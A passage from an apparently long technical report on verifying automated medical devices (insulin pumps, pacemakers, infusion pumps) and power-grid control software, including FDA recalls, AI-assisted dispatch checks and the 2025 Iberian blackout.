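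## Automatic dosing and stimulation of patients

To keep glucose in range, an automatic insulin system has to estimate every few minutes how much insulin the body will need over the next few hours. It relies on delayed glucose measurements, and the insulin it delivers acts slowly.

### One turn of the insulin loop

If blood glucose rises by 0.1 mmol/L a minute after a meal and the sensor lags by ten minutes, its reading is 1 mmol/L too low. Fast-acting insulin is slower still, starting to work after 10 to 15 minutes and peaking after one to two hours (Al-Dhaleai, Khan and colleagues, 2026, *Artificial Pancreas and Closed-Loop Insulin Delivery*). The body can take six hours to absorb it fully (Venugopalan, Vijayanand and colleagues, 2024, *GlucOS*). The software therefore keeps a running estimate of the insulin still active from earlier doses.

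Meals need the largest doses, and most systems still rely on the patient to announce them. A pump's dose calculator typically works like this:

dose = C/r + (G − T)/s − A

An insulin pump can calculate a mealtime dose by adding the insulin needed to cover the carbohydrate to the insulin needed to bring glucose down to its target, then subtracting the insulin still active from earlier doses. Suppose a patient with a glucose of 10 mmol/L and a target of 6 is about to eat 60 grams of carbohydrate, and 1.5 units are still active. If one unit covers 10 grams of carbohydrate or lowers glucose by 2 mmol/L, the dose is 6 + 2 − 1.5 = 6.5 units. If the pump had lost its record of the active insulin, it would give 8 units, and glucose would end up near 3 mmol/L instead of 6. If the patient leaves half the meal, the dose is three units too large, enough to lower glucose by another 6 mmol/L.

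Between meals, the system adjusts basal insulin, a slow background flow. A PID controller, the simpler kind, reacts to how far glucose is from the target, how long it has been off target and how fast it is changing. Model predictive control uses equations describing the body to forecast glucose, then picks the doses with the best forecast. In a randomised trial that Al-Dhaleai and colleagues cite, patients spent 74.4% of the time in the target range with a personalised predictive controller and 63.7% with PID. In a pilot trial, a neural network did about as well as a predictive controller (86.1% against 87.5%) with a sixth of the computation. *A Review of Safety and Design Requirements of the Artificial Pancreas* (Blauw, Keith-Hynes and colleagues, 2016) recommends a fallback, such as the patient's preset basal rate, if readings stop for more than 10 to 20 minutes.

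The formula is easy to verify because it takes one line of code. The record of active insulin is harder to verify because it has to survive a battery change or a crash. Whether 6.5 units is a safe dose depends on r and s, which doctors can only estimate and which change with exercise and illness.

### Hearts, brains and anaesthesia

Pacemakers have worked in a closed loop for decades. They sense the heart's electrical signals and send a small pulse when a beat is late. Implanted defibrillators detect dangerously fast rhythms and stop them with a shock. Both act within seconds, so no person can check a decision first.

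Deep brain stimulators treat Parkinson's disease with pulses from electrodes in the brain. Older models stimulate at a constant setting. Adaptive ones measure a brain rhythm linked to the symptoms and adjust the stimulation to match. The FDA approved one from Medtronic in 2025. Engineers could prove that such a device never exceeds a limit on electrical current. Proving something about the treatment's effect would be difficult, because there are no agreed equations relating the rhythm to a patient's stiffness or tremor.

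Anaesthetists in Europe widely use pumps that aim for a chosen concentration of the anaesthetic propofol. The pumps calculate the concentration from equations for an average patient instead of measuring it, and for some people the prediction can be wrong by up to 100%, according to *Synthetic biomedical data generation in support of In Silico Clinical Trials* (Simalatsar, 2023). The anaesthetist closes the loop by watching the patient and changing the target. Some experimental systems do this automatically with an index of brain activity that runs from 0 to 100, but researchers dispute how well the index reflects the depth of anaesthesia.

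### A pacemaker and a model heart

In 2007 a group at McMaster University in Canada challenged researchers to verify a pacemaker, using a specification released by its manufacturer. Many used timed automata, which are state diagrams with clocks. The clocks can show infinitely many times, but a model checker can sort these into finitely many groups and check every group. *Real-Time Systems Modeling and Analysis* (2018) explains why timed automata suit the heart, whose behaviour depends largely on timing.

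A simplified pacemaker has leads in an upper chamber of the heart, the atrium, and a lower one, the ventricle. After each atrial beat, it waits 150 milliseconds for the ventricle to beat and sends it a pulse if it doesn't. The ventricle must never go more than 1,000 milliseconds without a beat, and the pacemaker must never send it a pulse within 400 milliseconds of the last one. A model checker can prove that both requirements hold for a heart that may beat at any moment.

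The pacemaker can still make the heart race while meeting both requirements. In some people, a pulse in the ventricle travels backwards and reaches the atrium, say 200 milliseconds later. The pacemaker treats this as a new atrial beat and schedules another pulse for 350 milliseconds after the first, but the limit delays it until 400. That pulse also travels backwards, so the heart beats 150 times a minute for as long as the loop lasts.

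Doctors call this pacemaker-mediated tachycardia. Pacemakers counter it by ignoring signals from the atrium briefly after each ventricular beat, though a signal that takes a slower backward path can arrive after that pause ends. According to *Show, Don't Tell* (2024), a 2012 study used the model checker UPPAAL to verify extensively how a pacemaker handles this condition. The checker can find the loop only if the model heart includes a backward path, so the same pacemaker would pass if tested with a simpler model heart.

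Defibrillators need a more detailed heart model, because they also analyse the shape of the electrical signal. Timed automata can't produce that shape, and full three-dimensional heart models are too complex for formal verification. *Model Checking Implantable Cardioverter Defibrillators* (2015) used a model of intermediate complexity, built from many small cells that pass signals to their neighbours, and limited how long each run could last. Other researchers used simulation instead. Simalatsar describes a study that tested two shock-decision algorithms on more than 11,000 virtual patients with 19 heart conditions. Its results broadly matched earlier clinical trials.

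In these projects, researchers verified their own models of a pacemaker or defibrillator. *End to End Verification and Validation with SPIN* (2013) notes that only the manufacturers know how most devices on sale work inside. Manufacturers may have done similar work privately, but the published proofs don't cover a pacemaker that a patient could have received.

### Proofs about the device alone

The FDA took part in a similar effort for infusion pumps, after receiving about 56,000 reports of problems with them between 2005 and 2009. Its researchers helped produce a generic model of a pump that gives a dose of painkiller when the patient presses a button, along with safety requirements that any manufacturer could use. One required the pump to give no such dose while an alarm is active.

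Baekgyu Kim and colleagues, some of them at the FDA, translated the model into timed automata and checked the requirements in UPPAAL. They then generated code from the automata and ran it on a real pump. The proof covered the model, and they used tests to check that the code behaved the same way. The work produced public reference material and a demonstration, not a product. It dealt only with the pump, not with the patient's breathing, which opioid painkillers can stop.

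Language models have since made proofs about the device alone very cheap. In *Formally Verified Code Synthesis for Structured Data Translation*, Samplawski and Cobb (2026) wanted to connect new devices to a mobile clinic that has no programmers on hand. They tested language models on writing programs to convert readings from a pulse oximeter, a fingertip sensor that measures pulse and blood oxygen, into FHIR, a standard format for medical records. They then used the proof assistant PVS to try to prove that every valid input gives a valid output, and another tool to translate the verified programs into C. All ten runs succeeded. On average, the first proof took ten minutes and cost 18 cents.

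The theorem covers only the format of the data. The output must contain a number for blood oxygen, but not necessarily the number that the device measured, so a program that always reported 98% would pass. The output must also contain a patient's identity and a time, which the input lacks, so the program has to fill those fields with its own text. The only valid oxygen readings are 88% to 100% and the code 127, so the theorem doesn't cover a patient whose oxygen has fallen to 80%.

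The theorem Samplawski and Cobb print allows more than one program. They conclude that the specification allows only one, because all ten runs produced essentially the same program, but the language models may simply have chosen the obvious one. The theorem would be much more useful if its input included every reading the sensor can produce, and if it required the output to repeat the measured value whenever the device marks that value as valid.

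### Three hundred simulated patients

Proving anything about the patient requires equations that describe the patient's body. For insulin, the best known are in a simulator from the universities of Virginia and Padova. It appeared in 2008 with 300 virtual patients: 100 adults, 100 adolescents and 100 children. All use the same equations, with different values for parameters such as insulin sensitivity. The FDA accepted the simulator as a substitute for animal trials of closed-loop insulin algorithms, and Simalatsar reports that it helped many developers win rapid approval.

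Success on all 300 simulated patients is far from a proof. If the developers had drawn them at random from the population, a perfect score would be compatible, at 95% confidence, with 1% of real patients doing badly. Each simulation also covers only one pattern of meals. In the original version, each patient's parameters stayed fixed, although real people respond differently when they are ill or have just been for a run.

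Researchers have tried to find failures that lie between the simulated cases. O'Kelly, Sinha and colleagues (2018), in *In-silico Risk Analysis of Personalized Artificial Pancreas Controllers via Rare-event Simulation*, modelled individual patients and their eating habits, then estimated the rate of rare failures using methods that need fewer runs. *Statistical Verification of Autonomous Systems using Surrogate Models and Conformal Inference* (2020) varied the time and size of an adolescent's two to five daily meals, and mapped with 95% confidence which combinations break a glucose limit. Sriram Sankaranarayanan and colleagues connected the actual software of an overnight controller, already in clinical trials, to a simulated patient and searched for conditions that drove the STL margin below zero. They found violations and proposed changes to the controller.

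Xin Chen, Souradeep Dutta and Sankaranarayanan went further and computed a reachable set for a simple controller that switches between preset basal insulin rates every five minutes, using a patient model with up to nine variables. They verified that the modeled glucose stays in a safe range through a 12-hour night. The result covers only one night without meals, and the model's equations could still be wrong.

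The most complete verified system is GlucOS, a phone app by Venugopalan and colleagues. A neural network proposes insulin doses, and a small trusted program compares them with those of a simple controller that reacts only to current readings. The network's doses can exceed the simple controller's by at most three hours' worth of background insulin. To test this limit, the researchers made the network propose ten times the right dose for 21 virtual patients. The patients spent 78% of the time in the target glucose range with the limit and none without it. When the network proposed its normal doses, the limit reduced time in range by less than three percentage points in every age group.

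Venugopalan and colleagues rewrote the dosing code in Dafny to prove it correct and found nine bugs, none of them in the core algorithms. The bugs were in places like the user settings, which affected dosing in ways that were easy to overlook. Dafny can't produce code in Swift, the app's language, so they translated the corrected version back by hand, line by line, and tested that the two matched. One person has used the full system to deliver insulin since November 2023, and six others tried only its alerts. Of the research described here, only the simulator clearly helped bring products to market.

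### When no single cap works

The drug pump from the earlier sections shows why the model of the body is the main obstacle. Its highest safe rate was 1 mg per litre an hour, given a limit of 10 mg per litre and a patient who clears 10% of the drug an hour.

If some patients clear only 5% of the drug an hour, the safe cap for everyone halves to 0.5. At that rate, a patient who clears 10% an hour levels off at 0.5/0.1, or 5 mg per litre. If the drug works only above 6 mg per litre, no single cap is both safe for the slower patient and effective for the faster one, so the pump has to determine how fast its patient clears the drug.

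The controller could stop the infusion and measure how fast the concentration falls. Suppose it falls from 8 to 6.55 in two hours, a clearance of 10% an hour. If each reading can be wrong by 3%, the true clearance could be anywhere from 7% to 13%. A cap of 0.7 on the infusion rate is safe across that range, but a patient at the top of it would level off at 5.4, which is too low. Measuring for four hours narrows the range to between 8.5% and 11.5%. A cap of 0.85 then keeps every patient in the range at or below 10, and infusing at the cap brings all of them above 7. However, the patient spends about an hour below 6 while the infusion is stopped.

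A personalised cap adds several things to prove. The calculated range must always contain the true clearance, provided that the readings are as accurate as claimed. The pump also needs a rule for when no clearance fits the readings, perhaps because a nurse has injected more of the drug. The clearance must also stay in the range until the next measurement. If the patient's kidneys began to fail and clearance dropped from 10% to 5%, a pump running at 0.85 would pass the ceiling in about four hours. The proof therefore depends on a medical fact, the fastest rate at which clearance can change, which determines how often the pump must measure it.

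*Reducing Conservatism in Model-Invariant Safety-Preserving Control of Propofol Anesthesia Using Falsification* (2018) describes a safety system for automatic anaesthesia that starts with a set of patient models and keeps dosing safe for all of them. The system discards models that don't match the patient's measurements as they come in, which lets it interfere less with the dosing.

GlucOS keeps one model and checks whether it still fits. If glucose falls at least 30 mg/dL (1.7 mmol/L) an hour faster than the model predicts, the pump stops delivering insulin. If this continues for two hours, GlucOS alerts the patient and hands over control. Such a mismatch can occur during exercise or if the pump's tube has hit a vein.

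Controllers that learn from simulated patients depend on them even more. Kwon, Lamp and Feng (2026), in *Safety Generalization Under Distribution Shift in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, trained eight kinds of dosing program to respect safety limits, but the programs often broke those limits on simulated patients they had not trained on. Adding a shield with a glucose forecast that adapts to each patient raised time in range by 13% to 14% for two of the stronger programs. But the forecast is itself a neural network, and the shield makes dangerous recommendations less likely but does not rule them out. The shield also pauses its forecasts between 60 and 80 mg/dL (3.3 and 4.4 mmol/L), where they had caused too many unnecessary corrections. Using the shield in a proof would require a guaranteed limit on the forecast's error for new patients.

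Balmus, Wang and colleagues (2026, *In Silico Clinical Trials in Drug Development*) found no published simulated trial with a full "digital twin", a model of one patient that keeps updating from that patient's data and guides the treatment.

### Recalls of insulin pumps and sensors

Recalls show which faults get past manufacturers' existing checks. The FDA puts the most dangerous ones in Class I.

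Some faults are plain coding errors. FDA's *Class 1 Device Recall Tandem Mobi Insulin Pump with Interoperable Technology* (2025) concerns pump software that estimated glucose trends across gaps in the sensor's readings. If glucose was above 255 mg/dL at either end of a gap, the estimate could be wrong, and so could the dose. Because 255 is the largest number that fits in one byte, this suggests an overflow like the one in Yakima, although the FDA doesn't give that as the cause. Trying to prove that estimates always lie between the two readings would probably have caught the error, whatever its cause. RegDataLab's *Z-0232-2026* (2025) lists 122,958 Tandem pumps that might give an unexpected correction dose when paired with a certain sensor, but the published description of this fault has too little detail to judge.

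FDA's *Insulin Pump Correction* describes a fault that a proof might have missed. Tandem's Mobi pump checks the current through the motor that makes it vibrate for alarms. Some versions could falsely detect a failure in this motor and then stop delivering insulin. Tandem had reported four serious injuries by November 2025. The code may have met its requirements, as with MCAS. To prevent this, someone would have had to ask whether a suspected fault in the vibration motor should ever stop the insulin.

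Model checking is often well suited to finding interface faults, because a pump has few screens. According to the FDA, some users of the iLet pump got stuck on the lock screen and could not change the insulin cartridge or announce a meal. The FDA's *Class 2 Device Recall iLet ACE Pump, iLet Dosing Decision Software* (2026) describes the opposite problem, in which anyone could get past the lock screen by pressing certain icons. A model checker that explored every sequence of taps would have found both faults.

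Typed numbers caused worse trouble. FDA's *Insulet Corporation Recalls Omnipod 5 Android App due to a Software Error* explains that the app ignored a leading decimal point, so typing ".2" requested 2 units instead of 0.2, and ".20" could become 20. The recall covered 28,919 devices in the United States, with two reported injuries. The FDA reports that in 2025 the iPhone version turned out to ignore decimal commas, so 0.1 could become 1 on a phone with European settings. A proof that the dose always equals the number typed would have caught both errors, but only if its specification covered decimal commas as well as decimal points.

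A phone app caused the most widespread battery problem. FDA's *Tandem Diabetes Care, Inc. Recalls Version 2.7 of the Apple iOS t:connect* describes an app that kept crashing and restarting. Each restart sent more radio messages to the pump, which drained its battery until it shut down. The recall covered 85,863 devices, and 224 people reported injuries. The first update didn't fully fix the problem. A proof that the app never crashes would have helped, but it would be stronger to prove that the pump answers only a limited number of messages an hour, because then no phone could drain its battery, whatever was wrong with the app.

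A pump may also fail to deliver what its code commands. AI Analytics' *FDA recall Z-1751-2026* reports that gravity causes Medtronic's MiniMed pumps to deliver too much insulin when they are higher than the point where it enters the body, and too little when they are lower. In some of Insulet's pumps, a small tear let insulin leak inside the case.

The worst harm came from glucose sensors that could read lower than the true level. In November 2025 Abbott told customers to throw away certain FreeStyle Libre 3 sensors because of this fault. FDA's *Glucose Monitor Sensor Recall* says the company had reported 860 serious injuries and seven deaths by 7 January 2026. Becker's Hospital Review's *FDA flags Abbott glucose sensors after deaths, injuries* reports that about three million of the sensors had gone to the United States and that Abbott blamed a manufacturing problem. People who trust a falsely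 low reading may eat sugar they don't need or skip insulin they do need. Abbott has separately corrected a small number of sensors that could read too high. In a closed loop, a falsely high reading can lead to an insulin overdose.

No proof about a pump's software would have caught either defect, and even the check in GlucOS could make things worse at first. If a sensor's readings quickly drift too low, glucose seems to be falling faster than the model predicts, so the pump stops the insulin that the patient needs. The pump alerts the patient two hours later, and the patient can then find the error with a finger-prick test.

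## Running a power grid by software

While an insulin pump has one controller and one patient, a power grid has thousands of controllers acting on the same network at once. Some respond within milliseconds and others plan a day ahead.

### From milliseconds to a day ahead

| Layer | Time scale | Task | Usual role of AI in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protection relays | Milliseconds to about a second | Disconnect equipment when current, voltage or frequency passes a threshold | Almost none; the logic and settings are fixed |
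| Inverters | Milliseconds to seconds | Turn direct current from solar panels and batteries into the grid's alternating current | Little; mostly conventional control |
| Frequency control | Seconds to minutes | Raises or lowers output to match supply to demand | Little; mostly conventional control |
| Dispatch | Minutes | Sets each generator's output at the lowest cost the network allows | Advice, mainly forecasts |
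| Markets | Hours to a day ahead | Decide which power stations will run | Forecasts and some automatic bidding |

Grid operators mostly use AI for advice. PJM, which runs the grid for about 67 million people in the eastern United States, uses a tool developed with Google to review applications from new power stations. In *First GridAdvance Summit Explores Applying AI to the RTO* (2026), PJM's chief strategy officer, Aftab Khan, also sees uses for AI in forecasting, planning maintenance and checking whether generators follow instructions, but rules out "autonomous operation of the grid". *Machine Learning Curves* (Walton, 2026) reports that the Texas operator, ERCOT, is working with MIT on machine learning for planning new connections.

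Utilities use AI to forecast demand and to decide which equipment to maintain first. *Utilities turn to AI to manage rising power demand — from AI* (Wilden, 2026) reports that results that are uneven or that nobody can audit are holding back wider use. The US Department of Energy's Genesis Mission is also funding AI tools to manage grid operations and support operators in real time, according to *AI Is Usually Cast as a Grid Burden* (Larson, 2026).

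The main exception is battery trading, where software such as Tesla's Autobidder places bids and schedules batteries without a person approving each decision. Software that only gives advice can also do harm. A bad forecast can leave too few power stations running the next day, and the alarm program that failed in Ohio in 2003 only gave advice. New York auditors warned of utilities' "growing dependency" on AI, according to an article listed in Utility Dive's *AI in the Power Sector*.

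### How fast frequency falls

When a power station disconnects, the remaining turbines make up the lost power for a moment by giving up some of the energy in their rotation. They slow down, and the grid's frequency falls with them. It starts to fall at a rate of:

P f / (2 H S)

P is the lost power, f is the normal frequency and S is the combined capacity of the machines still connected. The inertia constant H is the number of seconds for which the energy stored in the machines' rotation could supply S. The 2 appears because a spinning object's energy is proportional to the square of its speed, so slowing it by 1% releases about 2% of its energy.

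In a 25-gigawatt (GW) grid at 50 Hz with an inertia constant H of 4 seconds, losing 1 GW makes the frequency fall at 1 × 50 / (2 × 4 × 25), or 0.25 Hz per second. If H is only 2 seconds, the frequency falls twice as fast.

Suppose batteries must replace the lost gigawatt. They do nothing for d seconds, while instruments detect the fall and software sends commands, and then raise their output steadily to 1 GW over r seconds. The frequency drops by the initial rate of fall multiplied by (d + r/2) before it stops falling. If d is 0.5 and r is 1, the drop is 0.25 Hz when H is 4 and 0.5 Hz when H is 2. The larger drop takes the frequency to 49.5 Hz, the bottom of Britain's normal range, so any further delay would break the limit.

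A proof that an inverter will respond in time needs an upper limit, not just an average, for every part of the delay, including measurement, communication, software and the inverter itself. If a program usually takes 20 milliseconds but occasionally takes a second because another task is using the processor, the proof has to allow for the full second.

The proof also depends on H, which changes during the day. Solar panels have no spinning mass, so when they replace steam turbines, the stored energy falls. A controller proved fast enough at H = 4 may therefore be too slow on a sunny afternoon, even with the same code.

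Another assumption is how much generation the grid could lose. On 9 August 2019, Britain lost almost 1.9 GW within minutes while holding reserves for a loss of 1 GW. The frequency fell to 48.8 Hz, and relays automatically disconnected customers. More than a million lost power for nearly an hour, according to UKERC's *Reflections From the Iberian Blackout* (2026). A proof that assumed a loss of at most 1 GW would have remained valid, but it would not have covered this event.

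### Controllers in power stations and substations

Much of the equipment in power stations and substations runs on programmable logic controllers, which are small industrial computers. Each controller repeats a cycle, called a scan, in which it reads all its inputs, runs the program once and then sets all its outputs. If each scan takes 20 milliseconds and an input changes just after the controller reads it, the output may not respond for almost 40 milliseconds. A proof about timing has to include this delay.

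CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, developed PLCverif, a model-checking tool for such programs, and has used it in production since 2019. Engineers state requirements by filling in sentence patterns, so they don't have to write temporal logic. *ESBMC-Arduino* (2026) calls PLCverif the most mature open-source tool of its kind. CERN uses it on its own equipment rather than a public grid, but the controllers are the same general type.

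*ESBMC-PLC* (2026) describes a newer tool that checks ladder diagrams, which are programs drawn like an electrician's circuit diagrams. The tool uses a version of the invariant method: it tries to prove that if a property held during the last few scans, it will hold during the next one. *ESBMC-PLC+* (2026) adds support for more languages and models how timers and counters behave from scan to scan.

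Nuclear regulators started asking for this kind of evidence much earlier. When Canada's regulator reviewed the computerised shutdown systems at the Darlington plant in Ontario around 1990, engineers wrote tables of what the software should do, derived separate tables from the code, and compared the two by hand. For Britain's Sizewell B reactor, analysts used a tool called MALPAS to check about 100,000 lines of protection software against its specification. Another team compared the machine code in the memory chips with the source code. In Finland, the research institute VTT has used model checking on nuclear control logic since 2008 and has found design errors.

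These systems have an advantage that grid controllers lack, because shutting down the reactor is nearly always the right response to danger.

AI systems can also write industrial controller code. In 2024 Mohamad Fakih and colleagues had language models write programs for these controllers, then checked the programs with a compiler and a model checker. Returning the errors to the models, along with better prompts and extra training, raised the success rate from 47% to 72%. Newer systems such as Forge have had higher success rates, though on other kinds of controller.

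The logic in a protection relay can be even simpler. For example, a relay might disconnect a solar plant if the voltage stays above 110% of normal for one second. A model checker can check every case, but engineers must first decide when the timer resets. *The Iberian Blackout* (Albustami and Taha, 2025) presents a method for predicting chains of relay trips. The method assumes that a timer resets as soon as the voltage falls below the threshold. In simulations of relays that reset only below 98% of the threshold, it failed to identify the first plant to disconnect in 3 of 33 dangerous cases.

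### Proofs about the network

Reachable sets can cover the physical behaviour of only a small grid. Matthias Althoff computed them for a standard test grid with 14 buses, the points where lines, generators and customers connect. Real transmission grids have thousands of buses. One 2,000-bus model that Albustami and Taha simulated has 4,179 variables that change over time. The certificate described earlier, for a much larger network of oscillators, relied on control inputs that real grids don't have.

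Dispatch is easier to analyse because engineers can treat it as a series of steady states. The central calculation, optimal power flow, finds the cheapest generator settings that satisfy the network's equations and limits. The equations are nonlinear, so an exact answer can take too long. *Neural Networks for AC Optimal Power Flow* (Giraud, Nellikkath and colleagues, 2025) reports on neural networks trained to approximate the answer on test grids with 57 to 793 buses. The fastest networks were 6,780 to 60,397 times as fast as a conventional program.

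Giraud and colleagues compared two designs. The first predicts only the generators' settings and leaves the rest to a conventional program that their verification method can't analyze. The second predicts the voltage at every bus. Simple arithmetic then gives the power flows, so a verifier can bound everything at once. They used alpha-beta-CROWN, the competition winner described earlier, to find bounds that hold for every combination of loads between 60% and 100% of normal.

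On the 793-bus grid, an ordinary network of the second design exceeded the voltage limits by at most 1% of normal voltage in 5,000 tests, but the verifier could guarantee only that it would never exceed them by more than 53 times normal voltage. For a single generator, the guarantee was that it would never exceed its power limits by more than 382 GW, on a grid whose total load is 13 GW. Both guarantees are true, but the calculated bounds grew far too loose to be useful.

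Giraud and colleagues then trained a second network with a penalty on the guaranteed worst case. This reduced the voltage bound from 53 times normal to 35% of normal, and the generator bound from 382 GW to 466 megawatts (MW). In the tests, this network exceeded the voltage limits by up to 5%, so its true worst case is between 5% and 35%. They accept that 35% may still be too much for widespread use. With the same training on the 57-bus grid, they could prove that no line would ever be overloaded.

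The penalty also made the network less accurate. On the 793-bus grid, its answers missed the power demand at individual buses by about 15% on average, compared with 10.5% without the penalty. Most of these errors cancelled out across the grid. Giraud and colleagues point out that operators can clip generator commands at their limits. But then other generators have to make up the difference, which changes the flows that the verifier checked.

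These networks take only the loads as inputs, so each guarantee covers a single layout of the grid. If a line is out for repair, the guarantee no longer applies.

### Checking the answer instead of the optimiser

Checking the one dispatch that operators are about to use is easier than proving that every dispatch the software could propose is safe. A program can solve the network's equations for that dispatch and compare every voltage, flow and generator output with its limit. It then repeats the test with each line, transformer and generator removed in turn. Engineers call this the N−1 test, because the grid has to survive the loss of any one of its N elements.

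Suppose a city needs 1,000 MW and can get it from a cheap power station over three identical lines, each able to carry 400 MW. An AI system proposes sending all 1,000 MW this way, which puts about 333 MW on each line. If one line failed, the other two would each have to carry 500 MW, so the check rejects the proposal. The three lines can safely carry only 800 MW in total, because any two of them must be able to carry the full load if the third fails. A more expensive local station has to supply the other 200 MW.

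On a grid with 10,000 elements, the check requires solving the equations 10,001 times. At a twentieth of a second each, that takes about eight minutes on one processor and five seconds on 100. Testing every pair of simultaneous failures would take 100 processors about seven hours, so operators usually test only the pairs they have reason to worry about.

As with a runtime monitor, engineers can replace the AI system without verifying it again. A second calculation can test whether the dispatch is also cheap. Leaving out some of the constraints gives an easier problem, whose lowest cost is never higher than that of the full problem. If that cost is £1 million and the AI system's dispatch costs £1.02 million, the dispatch costs at most 2% more than the cheapest possible one.

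If the check rejects a dispatch, the operator cannot rely on the previous one for long, because demand changes. The control room therefore needs a conventional optimiser in reserve to compute a replacement.

The check can also approve a dangerous dispatch if its data are wrong. Suppose a repair crew has taken one of the three lines out of service, but the database still lists it as working. The check approves 800 MW, which fully loads the two remaining lines. If one of them fails, the last line has to carry twice its limit.

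The standard test also covers only the state the grid settles into after each failure, not the seconds before it settles, when power can swing between regions or relays can disconnect more equipment. Control rooms already run a similar test on the current state of the grid. Albustami and Taha point out that this test checks flows and voltages on the transmission network but not the thresholds of relays inside power plants.

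### The blackout of 28 April 2025

Those relays were central to the blackout in Spain and Portugal, which was mainly a failure to control voltage. Voltage depends on reactive power, energy that flows back and forth in an alternating-current network without doing useful work. Equipment can raise the local voltage by supplying reactive power or lower it by absorbing reactive power.

About half an hour before the blackout, power began swinging back and forth across the European grid. *Effect of Transmission Line Switching on Damping of Interarea Modes* (2026) describes how Spanish operators reduced exports to France and switched in 11 more lines. The swings died down, but the voltage rose because lightly loaded lines supply reactive power.

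Shortly after 12.32 pm, large renewable plants reduced their output by about 500 MW. Under Spanish rules, these plants absorbed reactive power in a fixed proportion to their output, so their absorption fell by about 100 megavars (the unit of reactive power) just when the grid needed them to absorb more.

At 12:32:57 on 28 April 2025, a transformer near Granada disconnected because of high voltage. This cut off 355 MW of generation that had been absorbing 165 megavars, so the voltage rose further and more plants disconnected. The *Expert Panel Final Report 28 April 2025 Blackout in Spain and Portugal* (2026) from ENTSO-E, the association of European grid operators, lists further losses of 727 MW at 12:33:16 and 928 MW over the next two seconds. By 12:33:21 Spain had lost its alternating-current lines to France and Morocco, and the whole system collapsed within seconds.

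### Which assumptions would have failed

A proof that this could not happen would have needed assumptions about the generators, the operators and the network. POWER Magazine's *Anatomy of a Blackout*, a summary of the panel's 472-page final report, and the other accounts show that several would have been false:

| Assumption | What happened | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Plants stay connected while the voltage is within the permitted range | Some relays had thresholds below the required level, and some acted without the delay that lets a brief spike pass | POWER Magazine |
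| Generators absorb more reactive power when the voltage rises | Renewable plants did not respond to voltage, and several large conventional ones met their targets less than 75% of the time | POWER Magazine |
| Operators can connect reactors, which absorb reactive power, in time | Reactors with about 42% of Spain's capacity were disconnected, and connecting them required manual switching | ENTSO-E |
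| The control room can see all the generation that matters | Rooftop solar systems that operators could not monitor disconnected as the voltage rose | POWER Magazine |

Even correct relay settings would have left little room for error. Spain allowed its 400-kilovolt (kV) network to reach 435 kV, but plants had to stay connected only up to 435 or 440 kV, depending on their age. The normal upper limit elsewhere in Europe is 420 kV.

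Two assumptions about frequency held, but the grid still failed. Red Eléctrica (2025), the Spanish grid operator, reported that inertia was above the recommended level, and the panel later concluded that even much more inertia would not have kept Spain synchronized with the rest of Europe. Automatic load shedding also worked as designed, but engineers had designed it for power shortages, and disconnecting customers can further raise an already high voltage. A proof that the grid would respond correctly to low frequency could therefore have been valid and still not have prevented the blackout.

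A frequency proof also depends on the assumption that the grid stays connected. While Spain was synchronized with the rest of Europe, turbines across the continent shared the effect of each loss of generation. Once Spain lost synchronization, its frequency dropped to 48 Hz within seconds, according to a preliminary account by EPRI (2025), an American electricity research institute.

The usual model of the network would not have been accurate enough either. Just before the Granada transformer disconnected, the transmission line there was at 417.9 kV, within even the stricter European limit. The relay measured the voltage on the other side of the transformer, where it was higher relative to normal, so a check based on transmission voltages would not have detected a problem. Albustami and Taha also report that the panel's steady-state models reproduced only 3 to 4 kV of the 16 to 17 kV rise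 at Granada in the final minute.

A badly chosen time limit could also have hidden the problem. Spain's voltage was above 110% of normal for 16 seconds. Europe's system for classifying grid incidents counts high voltage as a violation only after 30 seconds, according to an extract from the final report in the Spanish blog post *Informe final sobre el apagón* (2026). A monitor that used this rule as its specification would have reported no voltage violation in Spain before the blackout.

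The collapse may also have been too fast for the software. In many control rooms, software reassesses the grid's security every five or ten minutes, according to EPRI's *Review of the Iberian Peninsula incident investigation* (2026). The final rise in voltage and the collapse took less than 90 seconds, so the software might not have run even once in that time. Operators had also made more than a hundred manual switching actions that morning, and EPRI warns that rapid switching can outpace these tools. Two Spanish electricity companies, Iberdrola and Endesa, paid for EPRI's review, but this point doesn't depend on who was to blame.

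### A check that includes the relays

Albustami and Taha's method addresses several of these gaps. For each possible event, such as a plant disconnecting or a line switching on, it calculates the voltage at every relay over the next second or two. If no relay can reach its threshold, the method certifies the event as safe.

Tests of the method covered 185 events in four model grids, including a 2,224-bus model of Britain's grid. In detailed simulations, 55 events caused further plants to disconnect, and the method flagged all 55. It certified 122 events as safe, and none of those caused a further disconnection. It raised five false alarms. On a 2,000-bus grid in a state like Spain's before the blackout, it flagged the drop in renewable output as dangerous in advance. Screening all 74 events took 220 seconds, so operators would have to run it before the voltage began to rise.

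These results compare one calculation with another, and both use the same description of the grid. The certificates would be much weaker evidence about a real grid if its relay settings were recorded incorrectly. The method also covers only events that someone has listed and only a short period after each one. In six cases on the British model, its recommended action kept every plant connected for the first second, but some plants disconnected later.

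Changing how the plants operate may work better than predicting when they will disconnect. When Albustami and Taha made the renewable plants on the 2,000-bus grid respond to voltage, none of them disconnected. The technology already exists. UKERC reports that the Spanish operator had asked for new rules and was waiting for regulatory approval when the blackout happened.

A proof would still need accurate data from thousands of plants. Albustami and Taha could certify 110 of the 185 events as safe with good voltage measurements at every relay, but none with measurements only from the transmission network. Even with good measurements, they could certify only one event across the three largest model grids when the relay settings were uncertain by 1% of normal voltage.

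## Joining verified parts into a very large system

Even with accurate data from every plant, engineers could not check a whole grid one state at a time. If 100 devices each have 10 possible states, there are 10¹⁰⁰ combinations. A computer that checked a billion a second would need 10⁹¹ seconds, and the universe is less than 10¹⁸ seconds old. Computer scientists call this state explosion.

If the devices are identical and it doesn't matter which one is in which state, a model checker only needs to count how many are in each state. That leaves about 4.3 trillion combinations, which the same computer could check in just over an hour. But location matters in a power grid, because a battery next to an overloaded line affects the grid differently from one 500 kilometres away. For systems like this, engineers prove properties of each part separately and then prove that the parts fit together.

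### Contracts between parts

An assume-guarantee contract states what a component guarantees if its surroundings behave as assumed. The basic rule for joining two components is that if A guarantees P, and B guarantees Q whenever P holds, then A and B together guarantee Q. Engineers can check A without a model of B, and they need only assume P to check B.

Suppose the operator of the 25-gigawatt grid from the previous section relies on 1,000 batteries to replace a failed power station. Losing 1,000 MW makes this grid's frequency fall by 0.25 Hz a second.

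| Part | Assumes | Guarantees |
|---|---|---|
| Operator's software and network | Nothing about the batteries | After a failure, a request reaches every battery within one second, for at most 1 MW and at most 30 minutes a day |
| Each battery | Requests stay within those limits | Delivers the requested power within one second of the request |
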